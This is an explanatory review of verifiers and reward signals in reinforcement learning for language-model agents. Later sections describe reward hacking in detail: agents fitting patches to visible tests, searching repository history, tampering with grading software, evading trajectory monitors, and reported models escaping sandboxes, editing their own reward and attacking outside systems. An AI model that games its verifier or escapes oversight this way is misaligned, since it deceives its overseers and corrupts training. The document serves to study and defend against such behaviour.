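The trained verifier beat a scalar model many times its size by more than 23 points on MATH-500. Most of that lead comes from reasoning in writing, since the same small model did nearly as well with only a prompt. Training and tools added 6.6 points. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with only 30 problems, the trained verifier beat the step-scoring model by two problems. All these results concern choosing among answers, so they don't show how reliable the verifier would be as the reward for a policy that learns from its verdicts.

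*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the trained model, called the critic, a narrower job. A response that must meet every criterion fails if it breaks one, so the critic only has to find the criterion the response is most likely to break. It names one likely failure, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or an input that might crash a program, and an external tool checks it. The critic gets the reward if the failure is real; otherwise the policy does. Both models keep training, so the critic can adapt as the policy's weaknesses change.

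In an experiment with eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the policy's stated facts were correct with this approach, compared with 86.7% with a method that checked every fact. This approach used about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. The critic can miss a failure, but if it reports one that doesn't exist, the response is marked down only if the external tool also errs. The approach therefore suits tasks where single claims are easy to check but a complete list of claims would be too long.

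### Judging a web page by using it

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, shows both the strengths and the limits of using rubrics to grade web pages. The team had eight models build pages for 671 tasks, with an average of 25.9 rubric items per task. More than a third of the items concerned whether features worked, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. Two judges, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max, scored the pages from screenshots and source code.

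The judges ranked the eight models almost as people did. The reported correlations imply that Qwen3.7-Plus put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as the human ranking, and Qwen3.6-Max put 25. But in 15,698 comparisons between two models' pages for the same task, the judges agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. Random guessing would agree about half the time if every comparison had a winner, so ties probably count as a separate outcome.

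The ranking can be nearly right even when most single verdicts are not, because averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels out many individual errors. This makes the judge more useful for benchmarks than for training, since GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Qwen3.6-Max was the better judge by overall ranking but the worse one on single comparisons, so developers who choose a judge by its rankings may pick the wrong one for training.

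Screenshots and code also reveal little about how a page behaves. A payment button may look right and do nothing. The Qwen Team therefore built a judge that operates the page, in three stages:

1. A model reads the rubric and the structure of the page and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. Software carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
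3. A judge scores the page from frames of the recording, the source code and the rubric.

A judge that plans every action in advance uses fewer resources than one that explores freely, and its errors don't build up from one decision to the next. But it can't follow up on something unexpected.

The team used both kinds of judge as rewards in reinforcement learning. With judges that saw only the code or fixed screenshots, the policy raised its score by writing more and more styling and script code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the policy scored higher on test tasks. The interactive judge gives little reward for extra code that doesn't change what happens in the browser.

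The team also had the interactive judge select the best of four attempts at each task, then fine-tuned a model on the selected attempts. The model's score on a benchmark with human graders rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't compare this with training on attempts selected at random or by a static judge, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the interactive judge.

Even the interactive judge is noisy. When it scored the same recordings five times, a model's rating on 300 tasks varied with a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 points. Claude Opus 4.7 led a version of Qwen3.7-Max by about 40 points, so the ratings can distinguish those two models. But each rating averages over hundreds of pages, and the score of a single page is likely to be less stable.

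### Inspecting a whole project

For projects built from scratch, the Qwen Team used an agent as the judge. The agent turns the project description into a checklist, examines and runs the code, and gives an overall score. The team measured the agent's accuracy on 104 tasks based on existing software projects, whose original tests could serve as an approximate answer key.

With the first versions of its instructions, the judge often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a program that wouldn't start. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, ran the tests that the policy had written, or excused failures. The team added an instruction against each problem. Over four versions, the share of tasks on which the judge picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. With a fifth version, which had even more detailed rules, the share fell to 59.6%,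 apparently because the model couldn't follow them all.

With the fourth version of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best project 70.4% of the time, compared with 67.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 62.6% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Picking the best of several projects is easier than judging whether one is good enough. A score of 8 or more was supposed to mean that a project was good enough, but the projects that Claude Opus 4.7 scored that highly averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests.

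Such a judge can still be useful for selecting training data. The team fine-tuned a model on 9,139 attempts that the judge had approved, which raised its score on building projects from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised it to 21.6. Training on all 19,050 unfiltered attempts, about twice as many, raised it to 24.8, slightly higher than the judge's selection did.

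### Learning from developers' reactions

People who use an agent also judge its work, usually without giving it a score. They may ask it to undo a change, rephrase a request or simply move on to the next task. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 trajectories in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant. A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. More than half of the negative replies were about requests that the assistant had understood but carried out incorrectly.

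Ordinary fine-tuning on all the responses gave an average of 41.8% on three versions of SWE-bench, but leaving out the responses that users criticised lowered it to 37.2%. A criticised response may still contain much competent work. Span-KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs of attempts, worked better. It trains the model to make praised responses more probable and criticised ones less probable, and to imitate the neutral ones. The resulting model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on an internal benchmark.

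These reactions reflect what the developer wanted more directly than a rubric does, but they cover only what the developer noticed and mentioned. A language model also has to interpret them, though this is easier than judging code because the model can recognise "The height is still not restricted" as a complaint without finding the mistake in the page.

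## How do grading errors change what the agent learns?

Tests, answer checkers and judges all make mistakes, and these mistakes affect the advantages used to update the policy. The harm depends on how often the verifier errs, but more on whether its errors follow a pattern the policy can learn. The simplest case is a verifier that errs at random.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

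A verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that it rewards. Its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct attempt earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rewards wrong attempts as often as correct ones.

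GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share c of the attempts is correct, the mean reward of a large group is c × (1 − FNR) + (1 − c) × FPR, which simplifies to FPR + c × J. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are therefore

correct attempt: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + c × J) = J × (1 − c)

wrong attempt: FPR − (FPR + c × J) = −J × c

A perfect verifier would give 1 − c and −c. Random errors multiply both by J, so they weaken the signal but don't change its direction as long as J is positive.

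Suppose a verifier rewards 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. The table shows what happens to 100 attempts at a hard task and at an easier one.

| | 5% of attempts correct | 60% of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts rewarded | 4.5 of 5 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong attempts rewarded | 19 of 95 | 8 of 40 |
| Share of rewards that go to correct attempts | 19% | 87% |
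| Average advantage of a correct attempt | +0.665 | +0.28 |
| Average advantage of a wrong attempt | −0.035 | −0.42 |

On the hard task, four out of five rewards go to wrong attempts, yet the policy still learns to favor correct ones. The 19 wrong attempts that are rewarded each get an advantage of +0.765, but the other 76 each get −0.235, and these negative advantages add up to slightly more than the positive ones. Nearly all the correct attempts get +0.765. Any particular wrong approach earns a reward only 20% of the time, less than the group's average of 23.5%, so it becomes less likely over many attempts.

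Dividing by the standard deviation makes grading errors more harmful on hard tasks. When 5% of attempts are correct, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.42, and in a large group the gap between correct and wrong attempts shrinks to 36% of its size with a perfect verifier. When 60% are correct, it shrinks to 71%. False positives also affect tasks that the model can't solve. If all eight attempts are wrong, a perfect verifier gives no learning signal, but a verifier with a 20% false-positive rate gives the group a mix of grades 83% of the time. The update then favours arbitrary wrong attempts, which cancels out on average but makes training noisier.

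### Training with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same factor and predict that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. They also predict that, for any positive J, errors slow learning without lowering the accuracy the policy eventually reaches.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests graded each attempt, and the researchers then flipped grades at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run and eight attempts per problem. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

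| FPR | FNR | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted directions. With the error rates from the worked example, the model improved by 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 points with accurate grades. The runs were too short to show whether it would eventually have caught up.

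False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. One likely reason is that false positives widen the spread of rewards on tasks the model usually fails, so each advantage is smaller after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Other experiments show that J doesn't fully predict the effect of grading errors, even when they're random. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting.

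That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. According to Rad and colleagues, such a penalty changes the prediction. Training settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. A smaller J moves that point closer to the reference model, and more training can't make up for the errors.

### Errors with a pattern

Most real verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on the attempt's content or the task. If the invoicing tests never export an empty list, they accept patches that crash on one. The policy can't learn a general habit from this gap, because the gap exists only in that task. A judge that approves any patch with a confident summary is more dangerous, because the policy can write confident summaries for every task.

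The worked example shows why J doesn't capture this danger. Suppose the 19 wrong attempts that earned rewards all contain the same phrase, and the verifier always accepts that phrase. The false-positive rate is still 20% and J is still 0.7. But each attempt with the phrase gets +0.765, while correct attempts average +0.665 because the verifier rejects a tenth of them. The update therefore reinforces the phrase more strongly than correctness, and as the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate rises.

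### One trigger word: from 85.6% to 0.6%

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such patterns on arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers are always known. They trained two models for 500 updates. Each update used four attempts at each of 64 new problems. They measured accuracy on 500 other problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2% correctly.

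| Error added to a perfect verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
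| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives in the table did little harm because the models learned to avoid the notation that the verifier rejected. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. But false negatives block learning if the policy cannot avoid them, for instance when the verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

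The two trigger words had different effects because the models associated them with different ways of answering. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of its answer and then solved the problem much as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word, every attempt earned the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the model learned to write code that was never run and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic, so accuracy fell sharply.

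Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo with 51 three-token phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how common it was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases found in worse answers caused collapse, while phrases found in better answers stopped progress early. Rarer phrases found in worse answers mostly disappeared during training and did no harm. A trigger also has to be rewarded reliably to cause harm. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

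J can't predict the collapse. If a verifier's only errors are false positives, its J is 1 − FPR, which is never negative, so the formula implies that the policy should improve or at worst stay the same. But the formula assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to be rewarded. It no longer applies when the verifier rewards one kind of wrong attempt more often than the rest and the policy can produce that kind at will.

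The researchers planted these triggers, but real judges have them too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a language model judged answers to competition mathematics problems. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses.

### Leaky tests that the policy did not exploit

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested whether ordinary weak tests cause similar harm. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 generated tests per problem.

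Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 updates, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests instead. The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 problems outside the training set, all graded with the extra tests, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), which was below the preregistered threshold of 1.5 points. The weak original tests inflated the training reward but did not detectably reduce the models' ability.

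Some of the extra rewards went to code with real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 48% of them to be wrong. The rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests that rejected correct code. But the policy didn't learn to produce more of these false positives, and their share of the rewards stayed flat. Their share didn't grow in 800-update runs with two other small models either, although the data for one model were too noisy to rule out a moderate rise.

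The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes, and the weak tests let them through. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so probably no single habit would earn rewards across many problems, the way "python" did. This also made the false positives predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with higher rates of these false positives tended to produce more undeserved rewards later (rank correlation 0.80).

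The result offers only limited reassurance. The models improved by 1.6 to 2.9 points on the two benchmarks that supplied the outside problems, so a loss of 0.7 points, which the study can't rule out, would be a sizeable part of the gain. The programs were also short, and the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters. The result does agree with the SWE-Gym audit, where adding tests for false positives made no detectable difference to benchmark scores.

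Some grading errors cause lasting harm even though the policy can't trigger them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers the model tended to give. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered the average score over five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. These errors reward mistakes the model is already inclined to make, so they don't average out as random errors do.

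### Why random rewards seemed to improve Qwen models

Random rewards can raise a model's score, even though the policy should learn nothing from them. If the verifier grades by coin toss, both error rates are 50% and J is zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from coin-toss or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

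In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. Once a token's probability has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. Once it has risen by more than 20%, the reverse applies. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect for such a token, so even random rewards make likely tokens slightly more likely on average.

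Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often reasons by writing Python code without running it. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on random or wrong rewards, it did this in about 90% of its answers. The same habit ruined accuracy in the decimal arithmetic experiment, so whether it helps depends on the task.

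Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had seen the benchmark during its original training. When they showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the model, it did not reproduce the rest of any problem. They accept that the limit favours likely tokens, but they believe it brings out memorised answers rather than a useful way of reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view by tracing the memorised answers to a few of the model's layers.

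Wu and colleagues also trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random ones gave no reliable gain. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because writing code might help with competition problems but not with long calculations.

Part of the gain may come from understating what the model could do before training, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue can happen in studies of this kind. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they put the questions in its official chat format. Much of its apparent improvement from training brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format.

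*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the probability-limit explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the effect too small to act as a learning signal, reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes the gains to model strength. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the cause is still unsettled. In the coin-toss condition of Rad and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Python problems, which fits the sceptical view.

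The dispute affects most of the evidence about grading errors, because 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters. The survey found no training studies of verifier errors in long agent tasks. The SWE-Gym audit, which the survey doesn't include, trained a coding agent, but it compared sets of tasks rather than varying the error rates directly. In long tasks, correct attempts are often rarer and the agent has more ways to influence its grade, so experiments on short problems may understate the harm from grading errors.

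### Correcting for errors

If developers know both error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) ÷ J

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.14 and a reward of 0 to −0.29. Correct attempts then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would undo the correction, so the methods that Gupta and Joshi describe apply it after that step. As J (1 minus the two error rates, here 0.7) approaches zero, the corrected values become very large and training becomes unstable.

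Another version of the correction needs only the false-negative rate. To estimate this rate during training, a small language model rechecked about 10% of the answers that a rule had rejected. In a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Such corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real rule-based checker, and up to 6.7 points with reward models whose error rates were estimated from a labelled sample.

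These corrections assume that every wrong attempt is equally likely to earn a reward and every correct attempt is equally likely to be denied one. The version that uses only the false-negative rate failed when the reference answers were wrong and taken from the model's own mistakes, even when researchers gave it the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either version against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

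Rechecking rejected answers with a second verifier, as TinyV does, can recover many false negatives but may add false positives. Suppose a rule rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model rechecks the rejections, recovers 80% of the correct answers among them and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. J rises from 0.90 to 0.93, but most of the verifier's errors are now false positives, which the policy might learn to trigger. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, rechecking added 2.3 points and made training 25.7% slower. Better grading doesn't always lead to much better training. xVerify, a trained verifier, was far more accurate than the math-verify library but improved the policy by only 0.8 points more.

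Hardening a judge against known triggers can also protect training. In the project Gupta and Joshi describe, the average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed because of false positives. However, the hardened judges still had weaknesses, and the researchers tested only one combination of policy and judge.

Egashira and colleagues tried occasionally using a trusted grader, which in their arithmetic task was the perfect verifier. Using it for one update in ten overcame most of the damage from "Certainly" and from rewarding near misses. With "python", accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the trusted grader for every second update to prevent this.

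In most cases the policy kept using the trigger even when accuracy recovered, because it learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then rewarded every attempt and stopped contributing to the updates, so all the useful learning came from the trusted grader.

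## What happens when the agent learns to satisfy the verifier instead of the task?

In the arithmetic experiments, a model could exploit the planted error only by writing a certain word. A coding agent has many more ways to influence its grade, because it can search files, run commands and change the code around the bug. Satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

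*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive, distinguished by how the attempt passed. If the agent makes an honest attempt to fix the invoicing bug and passes only because no test exports an empty list, the result is an ordinary false positive. It is reward hacking if the agent instead works out which cases the tests cover and writes code that handles only those.

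The submitted code can even be correct. If the agent finds a copy of the project's real fix and submits it, the invoicing program works, and tests that examine only the final code can't detect the copying. But the agent has practised looking up an answer, which won't help a programmer whose bug nobody has fixed yet.

### How training strengthens a shortcut

Suppose the policy searches for an existing fix in one attempt out of eight. The search earns the reward 90% of the time, while honest debugging earns it 20% of the time. The average reward is then

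(1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.2) = 0.2875

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an attempt that searches has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.2875, or about +0.61, and an honest attempt has 0.2 − 0.2875, or about −0.09. Training therefore makes searching more common, even though honest debugging produced most of the successes at the start. Searching can then earn reward on every task that leaks its answer.

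Most gaps that agents exploit fall into three kinds. The environment may contain traces of the solution, the tests may cover so little that code can pass without solving the problem, or the agent may be able to alter the tests or the software that runs them. Cleaning the repository's history and grading in a separate sandbox help against leaks and tampering, but neither makes weak tests more thorough.

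The policy has to find a flaw in the verifier before training can reinforce exploiting it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Experiments on small models may therefore understate how readily a stronger agent would hack the same verifier.

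### A monitor that reads the whole trajectory

The Qwen Team had already taken precautions in its software environments. It removed later changes from each repository's history and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models, still found many suspicious behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
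|---|---|---|
| Any (all attempts) | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving solution files | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that its precautions removed much of the benefit of tampering and of searching the history, but not of actively seeking the solution. The pass rates are only loose evidence for this, because an agent may resort to shortcuts mainly on tasks it finds hard. A shortcut can therefore help even if attempts that use it pass less often than average.

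To discourage shortcuts, the team added a monitor to Qwen-Turbo's reinforcement learning. The monitor checks a log of each attempt's commands, network connections, file access and edits against a list of high-risk patterns, such as opening a page that shows the original fix. When an attempt matches a pattern, the training system penalizes that attempt's tokens.

The team updates the list of patterns during training. After each interval, it samples recent attempts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer checks them for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list for the next round.

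The team compared this run with one that had no monitor. It called a success "hacked" if the attempt passed the tests and triggered the monitor, and "clean" if the attempt passed without triggering it. The figures are shares of all attempts:

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
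| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and hacked successes, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at test results would have picked the model trained without the monitor, which behaved worse. In that run, the pass rate could keep rising while clean successes declined, and clean successes dropped sharply late in training.

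Part of the 20-point rise in clean successes probably comes from tasks that the model could already solve and now solved without the shortcut. The clean rate counts all hacked attempts as failures, even though some might have succeeded without the shortcut, so the rise doesn't mean that the model could solve 20% more tasks.

The monitor also determines which successes count as clean, so a success that used a shortcut it missed is counted as clean. Training with the monitor also gave the policy an incentive to develop such shortcuts. The AI reviewer should catch some of them, but the team doesn't report an independent check of the clean successes. Known shortcuts fell sharply and consistently across the benchmarks, but the true rate of hacking after training remains unknown.

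### Auditing environments by attacking them

A monitor has to detect each shortcut as it appears, but developers can also look for gaps in the verifier before training by asking a model to attack the environment. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three models attack 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code. The models earned full marks without doing the work on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they did so on 47 of 89 tasks (53%).

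A language model decided which of these passes were hacks. For software tasks, running the code can provide stronger evidence. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write patches that passed the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. A second model then wrote scripts that compared each passing patch with the reference fix on several inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

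The same tests were much weaker against a stronger model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable, compared with an average of 57.8% over three runs with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures include differences that the issue may allow. Differences on inputs that the issue itself describes are better evidence that a patch was wrong, and these occurred in 8.2% of tasks with Sonnet 4 and 21.8% with Sonnet 5.5.

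The comparison with the reference fix matters because an attacker may solve the task by accident. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix. An audit that counted every passing attack as a hack would have exaggerated the problem.

Rajan also examined attempts from the 5,016 used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The patches from those attempts had all passed their tests. Rajan tested 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on an input described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed the patches, both models called 6.4% wrong, and at least one called 10.5% wrong. No person checked these verdicts.

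Some of the wrong patches checked for the specific inputs used in the tests, while others contained ordinary mistakes, such as dropping a security check. Fine-tuning on passing attempts teaches the model to imitate both kinds of patch.

Agents don't necessarily hack a task just because it can be hacked. On DeepSWE, single attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but a model reviewing 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard judged only 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. The agents on the leaderboard were presumably trying to solve the tasks, whereas the attacker was told not to. An audit measures what a policy could exploit if training pushed it to do so.

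### Repairing verifiers by repeated attack and defence

One repair is to write a test that rejects the wrong patch, but models often do this badly. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote for this purpose also rejected the reference fix. A language model judging the repairs reported seven tasks as fixed, but running the tests showed that only one was. Rajan got better results by running each new test on both patches and keeping it only if the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM's training data.

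Such a test may still miss the next wrong patch. Human repair doesn't remove every gap either. Rajan's attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of that benchmark.

Zeng and colleagues therefore repeat the cycle of attack and repair. Their system first moves grading into a separate sandbox and copies in only the files the agent must produce for the task. One copy of a model, the hacker, then reads the verifier's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, another copy, the fixer, changes the verifier or the list of files allowed into the grading sandbox.

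Each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer must confirm that it doesn't weaken the tests or change the task, known correct solutions must still pass, and a fresh agent must be able to solve the task without seeing the verifier. The hacker then attacks the repaired version for up to 15 rounds.

The researchers used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to repair 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested the results against stronger ones. The table shows how often attempts by Claude Opus 5 succeeded:

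| State of the verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After all repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The repairs held up well against a stronger agent that couldn't read the verifier, but poorly against one that could. A policy in training normally can't read the verifier's code, but it may make thousands of attempts and learn from every reward. Its ability to exploit the verifier is probably somewhere between those of the two agents, so the 12.1% may be too optimistic for a long training run.

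Repeated repair worked better than a single repair. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks and then repaired each verifier once, with the same checks, attacks with access to the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Effective repair also required the hacker to be able to read the code. When it couldn't, the final attack success rate was 91.2%.

A verifier that rejects more of everything is harder to hack but worse for training. The checks on repairs prevented this. Without them, attacks succeeded less often (57.5%), but the success rate of honest attempts also fell, to 71.2%.

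Results were less favourable on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Attacks by Claude Opus 5 without hints fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and honest success by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Zeng and colleagues haven't trained a policy on the repaired environments, so it's unknown how much the repairs would reduce hacking in training.

### What Anthropic found in its own training

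In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its model Mythos Preview, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Some environments did mention a reviewer, and the model had carried the habit over to the rest. It also kept adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

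By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after repairing them. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

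That summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic identified four incidents, three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article.

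These incidents happened in evaluations, so no weight update reinforced the break-ins. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its own incidents, but it also blames the test setup, in which the models were told they had no internet access when they did.

Afterwards, the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It added a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment, and designed the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Some environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

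### Does hacking lead to broader misbehaviour?

Anthropic tested its suspicion in a November 2025 study. Models that learned to hack its production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. Anthropic's researchers had first taught the models about hacking strategies through prompts or extra training documents. When the models later worked as coding agents, they attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself.

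That setup doesn't show whether the broader misbehaviour depends on knowledge the researchers supplied. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied this question outside Anthropic's production environments and found some of the same effect.

In a larger test described in August 2026, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function and gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much in the security simulations.

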